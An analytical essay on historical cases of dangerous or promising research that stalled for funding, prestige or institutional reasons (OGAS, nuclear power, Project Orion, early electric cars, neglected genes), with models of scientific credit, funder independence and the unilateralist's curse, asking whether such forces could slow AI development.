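# Dangerous Research That Stalled for Social Reasons, and Whether AI Can Rely on the Same Forces

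## What counts as a stall with social causes

Societies leave technologies undeveloped for different reasons. In 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, Italy held a referendum on nuclear power, and the anti-nuclear side won 70–80% of the vote on each of three questions. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study from AI Impacts, reports that Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990. In the Soviet Union, the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov planned a national computer network called OGAS. No law forbade it. Glushkov asked the government for money in 1970 and did not get it, according to getAbstract's summary of an essay by the communication scholar Benjamin Peters. Peters told Gizmodo that the Soviet networks failed because of competition and infighting among the institutions involved, while the American ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, grew with state funding.

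OGAS was not obviously dangerous, but some dangerous research has ended the same way, losing its funding or reputation for reasons that had little to do with the danger. This matters for AI because many people doubt that anything can slow a technology with such large rewards. If indifference and rivalry have slowed dangerous research before, they might slow AI too, or someone might cause them on purpose. That argument needs real cases, and nearly every candidate has a more ordinary explanation.

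### Definitions and rival explanations

A *stall* is a long period in which a line of research gets far less work than its promise, as people judged it at the time, would predict. *Social causes* are funding, prestige, careers, rivalry between institutions and a community's sense of what is respectable. *Deliberate restraint* is a decision to hold back from a technology because of the harm it could do.

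A stall caused by restraint can look the same in the record as one with social causes, but the two end under different conditions. People who held back out of fear still have that reason when funding arrives, while a scientist who only lacked a grant may start immediately. The cause of a stall therefore affects its *durability* (how long it lasts and how large a change is needed to end it) and what would bring a *restart*, the return of serious work.

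One has to rule out technical failure before blaming a stall on funders or fashion, and disuse is poor evidence of technical failure. Improbable Research's *To fail by looking at all ‘failed’ technology as failure* (2012) cites an example from the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who traced why households use electric refrigerators instead of gas ones. Gas refrigerators worked fine. Cowan calls such things "failed machines", and there are many of them.

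A technology can also work but be of no use to anyone. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas mentions Edward Teller's plans for a 10-gigaton bomb. It would have had 670,000 times the yield of the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and it is hard to think of a target that would have required it. The bomb never got past the design stage.

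Law is usually the easiest rival explanation to check, because statutes and treaties are public. But Maas gives an awkward example, in which people in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

### Four questions for any case

1. **Did competent people at the time think the work feasible?** A yes counts against technical failure. The witnesses may not be independent, though. Once a subject has a bad name, able people stop studying it, and their low opinion of it can be part of the stall.
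2. **Did anyone stand to gain from it?** This has to be someone who could have paid for the work and kept enough of the benefit. A gain spread thinly over a whole population tempts nobody in particular.
3. **Did fear of harm drive the decision?** If so, the case is one of deliberate restraint. Papers from before the decision are worth more than memoirs, because an official who cut a budget for dull reasons may later prefer to remember having scruples.
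4. **Did work resume when money or status changed, without a technical breakthrough?** This is the nearest thing history offers to an experiment: the social conditions change and the technology stays put. It is rarely clean, since tools improve over any long gap, and a stall that has not ended cannot supply an answer.

Once law has been ruled out as the cause, a clear stall with social causes is one where the answers to the four questions are yes, yes, no and yes. OGAS comes close to meeting this test. New East Digital Archive reports that Leonid Brezhnev and Aleksei Kosygin had promised to back Glushkov's plan when it went to the Politburo, so powerful people evidently saw something to gain. The Red Army had opposed an earlier idea for a public network because it did not want to share its computers with civilians, which is rivalry between institutions rather than fear of harm. But ARPANET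 shows only that engineers of the time could link computers together. Glushkov wanted to run much of a planned economy through the network, which is far harder, and the project was never restarted to test whether that was possible.

### Why most cases are mixed

One cause of a stall can produce another. American nuclear power at first got cheaper in the usual way, with each doubling of total capacity cutting the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of lessons from the group's case studies, argues that builders therefore had fewer chances to learn how to build cheaply and safely. Someone looking at the price decades later could truthfully call nuclear power uncompetitive and blame the stall on that, but the high price was partly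 a result of the earlier regulation and opposition.

Other projects stalled for several reasons at once. Project Orion was an American plan to drive a spacecraft with a series of nuclear explosions. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked on it and later testified in the Senate hearings on the nuclear test ban treaty, told Retro Report that the treaty "meant death to Orion". Law was therefore one cause. In an interview for Web of Stories, Dyson also recalled calculating how many people the fallout would kill. The team judged the hazard acceptable, and small compared with coal mining or traffic accidents, but could see that fallout would be the major obstacle. So fear of harm also played a part, though it was mostly felt by people outside the team. Funding was another cause, because the Air Force would not continue without NASA's support and ended the project in 1965. The lesson a writer draws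 about what stops a technology depends on which of these causes they pick.

To decide whether a stall had social causes, we can ask whether the research would have gone ahead if only the money or the reputations had been different. This question still applies if the split between social and technical causes is somewhat artificial. What counts as useful depends on what a culture wants, and a car with a short range is a failure only among people who want to drive far. But if we called every cause social, the word would no longer distinguish some stalls from others.

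### The AI Impacts list

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects cases in which someone seemingly had a large incentive to pursue a technology and did not. Most entries are what the group calls resisted technological temptations. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as situations where an actor could have expected to capture substantial value but held back because of downsides that would not directly affect that actor. This is very close to deliberate restraint. Because AI Impacts was looking for people who resisted, the list is a poor place to find people who simply lost interest or funding.

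Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases for the project: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials. AI Impacts estimates that some countries give up $1–10 billion in value a year, along with 1,000 to 10,000 lives, by resisting nuclear power. Of the three, only geoengineering was held back mainly by what a research community finds respectable. Climate scientists long treated the subject as off limits.

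The obstacles to nuclear power have mostly been binding laws and regulations. Besides Italy, AI Impacts names Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Georgia and Uruguay as countries where nuclear power is illegal. It is legal in the United States, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Protests caused some of this, but Heninger could not determine whether activists had aimed for higher costs or the regulator had no stake in whether plants were built. These obstacles were also local. France gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants, so Italy's refusal did not stall the technology itself.

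In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. Ethics boards decide whether to allow these trials, and in the United States the boards date back to a 1974 law. A board that approves a trial takes the blame if it goes badly and gets little credit if it saves lives, so it has a strong incentive to refuse. The method was well established, with at least 60 challenge trials worldwide between 1970 and 2018, but the first one for a COVID-19 vaccine came only after regulators had approved several vaccines through the usual process. AI Impacts suspects that a company that defied the rules would have lost its standing in medicine. That is a social penalty, but it protects an ethical rule meant to prevent harm.

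The vaccine case is also weak because it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more if vaccines had come a month or two sooner, even though many more people would have lived. AI Impacts calls this kind of uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation.

Stalls with social causes would fit better in a second list on the same wiki page, which covers other failures to pursue a technology that would have been worthwhile. It has three entries: AI winters (periods when AI research lost funding and interest), the delay in nuclear weapons research early in the Second World War, and Excalibur, presumably the American missile-defence project of that name. AI Impacts marks all three as not investigated. The group last changed the page in October 2023, and the wiki's index still listed only the original three case studies in May 2026.

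### Maas's longlist

Maas's collection is much longer and looser. In comments on online forums, Maas described a preliminary longlist of "about 160 candidate cases", with subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well each case transfers to advanced AI. The 2022 essay draws on this list and distinguishes six causes of long delays, only some of which are social as defined above.

| Cause of delay | Maas's example | Is it a social cause? |
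|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed an easy invention | The flying shuttle, which came to weaving in 1733 after five thousand years | No. The promise was not apparent to anyone |
| Doubt about the law | Mechanised sawmills in England | Partly. The belief was false, but it worked like a ban |
| Local cultural preference | Electric cars in the United States | Disputed |
| Government policy | The Tokugawa shogunate's 250-year firearms ban | No. This is law |
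| Political or bureaucratic infighting | Delays in India's nuclear weapons programme and the early Soviet long-range missile force | Yes |
| Earlier choices drew money and attention elsewhere | Neural networks, which lost out to symbolic AI | Partly. The available hardware mattered too |

A separate list in the essay covers projects that were deliberately abandoned or never pursued, for very mixed motives. It includes radiological weapons and OGAS, as well as French hovertrains, whose abandonment Maas attributes to conflicts of interest among the state elite. Maas also lists Excalibur as a project the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments, but AI Impacts leaves it out of its list of resisted temptations. Two careful compilers can evidently assign the same project to different causes, and neither has yet published a case study that would settle the question.

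Maas once expected to turn the longlist into a paper or post "within the next month or so", but no published analysis of the full list seems to have followed. The notes to a later podcast interview with Maas, *Can we pause AI Development?*, still describe the database as incomplete. Both catalogues are best read as lists of leads, because nobody can work out from them how common stalls with social causes are.

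### Missing cases and misread ones

Unbuilt technologies are hard to count, partly because they leave few records. History books cover the weapons that were built, while proposals that went nowhere become what Maas calls "obscure footnotes". Even when a record survives, later readers may assume that the technology was never viable and that the people who dropped it knew this. This assumption is hard to refute because an abandoned project produces no working device. On this view, there are more cases than any list shows.

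The opposite mistake is at least as easy to make, because a good invention defeated by a silly prejudice makes an appealing story. The QWERTY keyboard was long the standard example of a market settling on the wrong design by accident. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, reexamined the typing experiments and early keyboard contests and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than its rival Dvorak. Historians can also make this mistake. Gooday, in *Re-writing the "book of blots"*, complains that they have not always stated their assumptions when they say a technology failed.

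Maas's own electric car example drew an objection of this kind. Maas attributed the stall to American buyers coming to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on a repost of the essay, found the masculinity story "deeply deeply implausible" and pointed to batteries instead. The comment relied on a chart showing that battery energy density rose roughly fivefold between 1990 and 2020, while no one had put a comparable number on the effect of masculinity.

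The historical evidence supports neither account very well. Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) used data on more than 36,000 passenger car models to model the choices of American car makers in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption of electric and gasoline cars*. Petrol, electric and steam cars were equal contenders in 1900, but petrol had won ten years later. They found that the main reason was the slow spread of electricity grids, which confined electric cars to the cities. They estimate that if the grids had come 15 or 20 years earlier, the balance would have tipped towards electric vehicles, especially in metropolitan areas. *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (Bakker, 2021) puts the electric market share at 68–79% if the grid had come twenty years earlier. These figures come from counterfactual simulations, so they deserve some caution. The batteries of the day were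 at least usable, since the average electric car of the 1910s went about 90 miles on a charge, according to Taalbi and Nielsen's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles* in Scientific American.

Ideas about masculinity don't explain why electric cars first lost to petrol, because the cars were mostly marketed to women only after they had begun to lose. Taalbi counted advertisements in *Electric cars were once marketed as ‘women’s cars’* and found that makers aimed 22% of electric models at women between 1900 and 1904, and 77% in the 1910s. In *On the gendering of the early American electric car*, Taalbi (2025) concludes that producers turned to women because they were already losing to petrol. Taalbi thinks the cars' feminine image later helped prevent a recovery, even when they had become cheaper to run.

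People still cite the early electric car in arguments about AI. Morrison (2025) opens an essay with London's battery-powered taxis of 1897, as a case of a technological genie "securely corked again". The American evidence suggests that nobody suppressed the technology. Manufacturers chose petrol because most of the country had nowhere to plug in a car. When electric cars did return in large numbers, they had far better batteries, so the case fails the fourth question.

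## Theory: why promising work is left undone, and how few people it takes to restart it

When research stalls for social reasons, able people pass over work that they think could succeed. This is stranger than the failure of the early electric car, which had a practical cause. Philosophers of science have shown that competition for credit among scientists can be enough to cause such a stall, without foolishness or conspiracy.

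### Credit and the choice of problems

Under science's priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and rivals get little or nothing, however close they came. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this rule benefits society because it spreads effort efficiently among research programmes.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, had already worked out the basic logic with the example of chemists who want the structure of a "very important molecule". They can use X-ray crystallography, which they all agree is more likely to work, or guess and build models. If each chemist picks the better method, they all use X-rays, and the community has nothing to fall back on if X-rays fail.

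Selfish chemists may do better. In Kitcher's model, whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. A chemist's chance of winning is therefore the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. Once many chemists are using one method, a selfish chemist can improve their chance by switching to a method that is less likely to succeed but has fewer users.

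This works only if peers will give credit for a success with either method. Suppose ten chemists use method A, which has a 60% chance of success, and success earns 100 points of credit. Each chemist expects 6 points. Method B has a 30% chance even with one person working on it, so the first to try it expects 30 points, and someone will soon switch. Now suppose the field considers B disreputable and would give a success only a tenth of the usual credit. A chemist who switches expects 3 points, so all ten stay with A, even though B is as feasible as before and nobody has banned it or called it dangerous. If only one of the methods can work, as Kitcher assumes for simplicity, the community has a 60% chance of success when it could have had 90%.

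The break-even point in this example is 20% of the usual credit, so a small gain in respectability that raises the credit for B from 19% to 21% could end the stall. Real thresholds are higher, because changing research direction also has measurable disadvantages.

Even when success would earn full credit, a project may attract nobody if it needs a critical mass of people. Kitcher considers methods whose chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. Suppose 100 chemists can choose between method A, which levels off at a 60% chance of success, and method B, which levels off at 30%, and each method needs 20 people to reach that level. If everyone uses A, each chemist has a 0.6% chance of winning the prize. Under Kitcher's equation, someone who moves to B alone has a chance of about 0.2%, so nobody moves. But if three people move together, each has a chance of slightly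 more than 0.6%. Others then have reason to join them, until about a third of the community works on B.

Kitcher's remedy is "a certain amount of local autocracy", in which a laboratory director switches methods and brings the staff along. This is one reason a *champion*, a well-placed person who secures money and protection for a line of research, can matter so much. In the example, a champion with two loyal colleagues is enough to get thirty people to switch.

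These models assume that scientists know what their colleagues are doing. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists who could see only colleagues within a certain distance, which represented ease of communication. The scientists chose between two projects with equal rewards and equal maximum chances of success, but the harder project needed more people. When the scientists could see everyone, they divided themselves sensibly between the projects. When they could see only 12 units, from a maximum of about 24, most chose the easier project, and below 7 units nobody chose the harder one. This happened because scientists who saw only a few colleagues thought the easier project was still short of people. The exact cut-offs depend on how densely the scientists are packed, but the result suggests that a field can be empty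 without stigma, since the simulation included none.

Kitcher later became more cautious about the benefits of competition. *Organizing Inquiry* warns that a reward that divides labour well in one situation may fail in a slightly different one, and that the desire for acclaim can push researchers towards conclusions that appeal to popular prejudice. The pursuit of credit also does not explain every case of neglect. In the "hardware lottery", for example, ideas are neglected because they do not suit the machines of their day.

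### Undone science

The credit model takes a method's bad reputation as given and does not explain who gave it that reputation. Sociologists have looked at that side of the problem. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) uses its title phrase for research that is unfunded, incomplete or ignored, but that social movements or civil society groups often think worth doing. It argues that elites set the agendas of both public and private funders, and because research is expensive, the work that gets done tends to suit those elites' interests.

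In one of their cases, the chemical industry spent about a century developing chlorinated compounds and markets for them, while alternatives got much less attention. An informant at the commission that advises the United States and Canada on the Great Lakes thought that the world could live without chlorine but never would, "because that is not our history".

Researchers leave promising work undone for social reasons as well as for lack of money. In 2002 and 2003, Joanna Kempner and colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about "forbidden knowledge". The researchers mentioned formal rules less often than unwritten ones, which they had learned when someone rebuked them or a colleague. Alcohol researchers said they could not run trials that taught alcoholics to drink in moderation, because a strong political constituency considered any goal except abstinence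 taboo. (A *taboo* here is an unwritten rule that makes studying a subject damaging to a researcher's reputation.) Some animal researchers had given up working with primates because they feared activists. They feared harm to themselves rather than to others, so this is different from deliberate restraint.

Kempner chose the fields to show the range of such experiences, so we cannot use the interviews to estimate how common they are. When a campaign group calls a topic neglected, this shows that somebody wants the results, but it is weak evidence that the research would succeed. For example, nobody can say how good the missing chlorine-free chemistry would have been. Three of the four studies that Frickel and colleagues combine concern health and environmental topics that challengers wanted more research on, such as the effects of pollution. The same pressures could keep people away from dangerous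 research, but this article is not evidence that this has happened.

The explanations so far differ in what they predict would restart the work. If credit is the obstacle, a prize or a famous convert should bring people in before any technical advance. If scientists merely cannot see what their colleagues are doing, better information should be enough. If the people who control the money are blocking the work, it should restart when someone else pays, even while the subject's reputation is still poor.

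Frickel and colleagues say elites tend to control which research gets done, but don't always. Funders differ, elites disagree among themselves, and some projects are cheap enough to do without a grant. The number and variety of these exceptions largely determine how long a stall lasts.

### How long a stall lasts

Suppose *n* funders decide independently, and each has a probability *p* of starting the work in a given year. The chance that they all decline is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one starts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over *t* years, the exponent becomes *n* × *t*. The table uses *p* = 2%, so each funder has a 98% chance of declining in any given year.

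| Independent funders | Chance that someone starts in the first year | Median wait | Chance that someone starts within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 34 years | 33% |
| 5 | 10% | 7 years | 87% |
| 20 | 33% | Under 2 years | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 87% | Under a year | Practically certain |

With a hundred funders, the work will probably start within a year, even though almost all of them oppose it. With only five, one of them will probably still fund it within twenty years.

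The 2% is only an illustration, but we can also work backwards from how long a stall lasts to each funder's chance of restarting the work. For a stall to have even odds of lasting fifty years, the combined chance of a restart must be about 1.4% a year. That is about 0.3% for each of five independent funders, or about one in 7,000 for each of a hundred. It is hard to believe that a hundred funders would independently be that unlikely to back a promising project. So when a stall lasts for decades in a field with many possible funders, either the work looked much less promising than its supporters think, or the funders were not independent.

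Funders often don't decide independently, because many of them ask established scientists in the field to referee proposals. If a hundred funders consult the same few referees and pay only when those referees approve, they act as a single funder. If the referees have a 2% chance of approving the work in a given year, the chance that it starts that year is 2%, rather than the 87% for a hundred independent funders, and the median wait is 34 years. If the funders rely on four separate groups of referees, they act as four funders, and the median wait is between eight and nine years. These figures may be too optimistic, because they treat every year as a fresh decision, while referees who made up their minds long ago will give the same answer next year.

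Adding an *outside funder*, whose money does not depend on the approval of the field's established scientists, shortens the wait a great deal, while adding another funder who consults the same referees changes nothing. An outsider who also has only a 2% chance a year of starting the work cuts the median wait from 34 years to 17. An enthusiast with a 10% chance a year cuts it to between five and six years, even if no other funder or referee changes their mind.

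However, a single grant is not enough to restart stalled work. A small one may produce one paper that everyone ignores. An outside funder who pays for one scientist may run into Kitcher's critical mass problem. The money also has to make up for the credit that the scientist's peers will withhold, and Frickel and colleagues note that researchers who complete undone science may lose standing for it. A rich outsider can solve both problems by hiring a whole group and paying it well.

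### The unilateralist's curse

The restart formula applies whether or not the work is a good idea. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) reaches the same formula by considering what happens when several well-meaning people can each do something that affects everyone. In one of its examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everybody knows.

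In their model, the action has a true value that nobody knows. Each agent's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and the agent acts if the estimate is positive. The errors are independent and are not biased in either direction. If the action is in fact harmful, and each agent has a chance *p* of mistakenly thinking it is good, the chance that at least one of *N* agents acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

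Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, so the action is a bad one. A single agent would mistakenly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%. This is the unilateralist's curse, and it can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. The average estimate in a large group may be accurate, but the most optimistic member decides what happens. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and overpay.

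The physicist Joseph Rotblat may be a real example. In 1939 he realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and at first he resolved to tell no one. Others had probably noticed the same thing and kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that Germany was likely to be working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. The silence had been deliberate, and it ended when one person's estimate changed. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak. They are more confident that Thomas Austin was wrong to release a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859.

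Under their proposed "principle of conformity", people in this position should act alone less often, by enough to cancel the bias. They can share what they know, though sharing is sometimes the dangerous act. They can correct for being the most optimistic, as careful bidders do in auctions. In one version of the model, where good and bad actions are equally common, each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. They can also defer to a vote, an institution or a custom, even one they think is mistaken. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference the following February.

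Of the remedies for the curse, custom is the most like a social stall. A taboo makes everyone in a field less likely to act and makes their judgements less independent, so it can protect against the curse although nobody designed it to. But a taboo discourages harmless work as well as harmful work. It also has little effect on outsiders, who are the most likely to break a stall.

The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block a project. If a project needs approval from five independent bodies, and each approves 80% of good projects, only 33% of good projects survive. Requiring more approvals therefore makes a stall last longer, while adding funders who could each restart the work makes it shorter. Predicting how long a stall will last requires knowing whether the work needs one approval or several.

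The main objection to the principle is historical. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might well have done harm in the past, because much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted online, builds on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer the historical objection by suggesting that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. They suspect that modern science has lost much of that deference, because it honours originality. This is plausible, but Kempner's interviews suggest that some deference survives. Answering the question requires counting both successes and failures, including the lone initiatives that failed and left little trace.

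### Must every possible technology be built?

Bostrom has also proposed a technological completion conjecture, which implies that no stall is permanent. It holds that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively stop, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The restart formula supports this, because if *p* stays above some fixed level, however low, the chance of a start approaches 100% as the years pass.

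The conjecture's weakness is that it has no deadline, so even a stall of two hundred years would not refute it. In *On Inevitability* (2026), Borretti makes the same complaint about claims that superintelligent AI is inevitable, and suggests attaching a number of years, so that "10-inevitable" means bound to happen within ten years. Borretti then argues that superintelligence is not even 10-inevitable, partly because so few companies can advance the frontier. But having few companies is not enough to cause a stall. If two companies each independently have a 90% chance of taking the next step in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 99%. A small group can agree to stop more easily, but each company's chance of taking the next step still has to fall.

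The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that building nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and pass on in person. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge, which can be put into words or symbols and copied in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge cannot be stored effectively that way. If designers stop designing and retire without training successors, some of what they knew disappears, and the weapon is partly uninvented, so later designers would have to invent some of it again.

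Their evidence includes how badly the first bomb-makers misjudged the task. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them to solve engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. This shows that the written physics was not enough in 1943, but not how much a later team would have to relearn with better tools and the knowledge that a bomb is possible.

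Both arguments fit the restart formula, but they differ on how *p* changes over time. If five funders each have a constant 2% chance of restarting the work in any given year, one of them eventually will. If that 2% halves every ten years, as experts retire and the work gets harder to resume, the chance that anyone ever restarts it is only about 78%, and nearly all of that chance falls in the first few decades. But general progress may raise *p*, as instruments get cheaper and more people can afford to try. Whether *p* rises or falls depends on whether tools improve faster than skills decay.

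Restarts by teams that have the old documents but no contact with the people who wrote them could help distinguish completion from uninvention. Success that comes quickly and cheaply favours completion, while success that takes nearly as long as the original work, or comes only after hiring the original team's former members, favours uninvention. Comparing two restarts of the same technology decades apart would be more useful, because the change in cost would show whether *p* was rising or falling.

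Simultaneous discoveries, which people often cite as evidence that inventions are bound to arrive, are weaker evidence than they look. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out that when similar scientists pursue similar projects, we should expect them to succeed together, even if there are only a few. Two discoveries by people who had read the same journals are therefore barely more informative than one. Matching discoveries in communities that had no contact would be much stronger evidence. Historians also seldom report on the teams that failed, so we cannot use a list of simultaneous successes to estimate how often nobody made an invention that was ready to be made.

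Uninvention applies to fewer cases than completion, and it applies best to technologies that people once built and then gave up. If research stalled before anyone built a device, there are few practical skills to lose, though restarting it may take much more work than the papers suggest. Software is harder to uninvent than a bomb because a program is a file that anyone can copy. Still, Borretti observes that the few people able to advance frontier AI keep moving between the same companies. One explanation is that some of what they know is not recorded in the files.

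## Statistics and surveys: how money and status steer research

The models don't specify how much money it takes to get a scientist to switch topics, or how quickly research resumes after a gap in funding. Economists have measured both, mostly in biomedicine. Researchers' choices are easy to trace there because many American researchers depend on one funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the National Library of Medicine indexes their papers by subject. None of these studies concerns a technology that could cause a catastrophe, and dangerous fields may behave differently, for instance because the work is secret or because only a government would buy the result.

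### Genes that almost nobody studies

Biologists have had a list of nearly all human genes since the Human Genome Project, but they mostly study the ones they knew about before it. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) combined data from 36 sources to find out why. The team trained a model to predict the number of papers about each gene from 430 features, such as the gene's length and how active it is in different tissues. For the 12,948 genes with complete data, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. Fifteen features accounted for almost all of the model's accuracy, and biologists had already suspected that these made a gene easier or harder to study with traditional methods. When the model also included the number of papers on the gene's relatives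 in other species, the correlation rose to 0.87.

The neglect therefore seems to have begun for technical reasons, but it outlasted them. Biologists had reported 16% of the genes by 1991, and those genes still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Another 27% of genes had never had a full publication of their own. For 83% of these, large-scale experiments had already produced data that could guide a first study. If the number of genes with focused studies keeps growing at its current steady rate, Stoeger and colleagues estimate that it will take at least five decades to study all genes sufficiently.

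Some of these neglected genes may deserve little attention. The unstudied ones turn up less often in large-scale experiments, so at least part of the pattern is reasonable. The most studied genes are also three to five times as likely as others to show signs of importance, such as a link to disease or a low tolerance for mutations, but they get about 13 times as much attention as the least studied. One neglected gene, C1orf106, had the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, and for years nobody followed up on it.

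A 2024 follow-up, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, found that unfamiliar genes often appear among the hits of an experiment, but researchers leave them out when they summarise and write up the results. They may do this because a familiar gene makes a more convincing story for referees, or because fewer ready-made reagents exist for a gene that nobody has studied.

The habit persisted early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020, *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* compared the early pandemic literature with genome-wide experiments that had flagged human genes likely to matter in the disease, and found that researchers had ignored those genes unless they were already well studied. The analysis came too early to show whether researchers turned to the neglected genes later, and nobody yet knew how important each gene was.

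No one forbade this work or attacked the people who did it. Stoeger and colleagues suspect that career risk is part of the explanation, because a young scientist who picks an obscure gene may find nothing that others care about. Some NIH programmes for exploratory research require no preliminary data, but the work they fund is as concentrated as other research, with 5% of genes accounting for half of the publications. Many laboratories could study these genes, but they use the same reagents and face the same career incentives, so they are much less independent than one would expect from their number.

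### What it costs to change direction

Part of the inertia comes from how hard it is for scientists to change subject. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated this difficulty using the NIH's requests for applications, which offer money for work on topics the agency has chosen. The data covered 453 requests from 2006 to 2009, typically worth $2–3 million each. Instead of responding to a request, scientists could apply through the open channel with almost any idea.

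Myers (2024) explains the reasoning in the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*. Applicants to the targeted requests were more likely to win, and the awards were larger. If scientists could have changed topic without any loss, they would have kept entering these competitions until the targeted requests were no more attractive than the open channel. That did not happen, so the remaining advantage indicates how much scientists thought they would lose by changing topic.

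Competition makes it harder to estimate how money affects scientists' decisions to apply. More money attracts more competitors, which deters some scientists, so money can appear to have less influence than it does. Myers therefore estimated how many competitors each scientist would expect, and then how the money and the topic affected the decision to apply, given that competition.

The resulting "elasticity of science" was about 0.1, so 10% more money moves a scientist about 1% away from their existing work. According to the abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), inducing a scientist to move by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

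ACSH's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, a secondhand summary of that early version, illustrates how small the move is. A scientist switches from a vaccine for one virus to a vaccine for another, with the same laboratory animal and the same approach. The summary describes this as a topic about 30% less similar. That agrees with the elasticity, since quadrupling the funds is a 300% increase, and a tenth of that is 30%.

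Money matters much less to scientists than how close the topic is to what they already do. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), which summarises the paper, reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a request had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. In Kitcher's credit model, chemists could change methods without difficulty. If real scientists find switching this hard, a stalled line of research has few plausible entrants, most of whom already work on closely related topics. A line with many researchers working on related topics is then easier to restart than an isolated one, even if both have the same reputation.

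These estimates apply to small changes of topic by established biomedical researchers. They don't measure the price of a large change, and students who have not yet specialised may be much cheaper to attract. The lecture also cautions that the results depend on the scale at which the NIH used such requests in those years. Researchers might respond differently if a government multiplied the budget.

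Myers found that winning a targeted grant had a lasting effect on the direction of a scientist's work, so a temporary programme can create expertise that outlasts it. The same switching costs can also keep a few specialists in an unfashionable field. Myers notes that being stuck in a field is good if the field later proves valuable. For a stalled line of research, this means someone may still know how to do the work when money returns.

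Job security affects who will take the risk. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) reports a nationally representative survey that offered academic researchers a hypothetical grant with randomly chosen terms and asked how it would change their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on people without tenure. Researchers may respond differently to a real grant. Still, an outside funder who wants to restart disreputable work may need to offer a secure post, because a five-year grant does little for someone who expects to be unemployable when it ends.

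Funding can also help lines of research it wasn't meant to support. Myers describes a study by Azoulay, Li, Graff Zivin and Sampat, who looked at research areas that got a windfall because of how the NIH ranks applications. Each extra $10 million led to 2.3 more patents from industry, and half of the extra patents concerned diseases other than the intended one. A stalled line of research may therefore get easier to restart even if nobody is working on it, as long as work continues in related areas.

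### When an eminent scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists between 1975 and 2003. All were still active in research when they died, and their median age at death was 61.

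For each of these stars, the economists took the papers the star had published as last author, the position biologists give to the head of the laboratory, in the last five years of life. For each paper, they used an algorithm to gather others on the same subject, and they called the collection a "subfield". Most subfields were very narrow. The yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had 12 of them, and the one around a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores contained 72 related articles. The economists compared all 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

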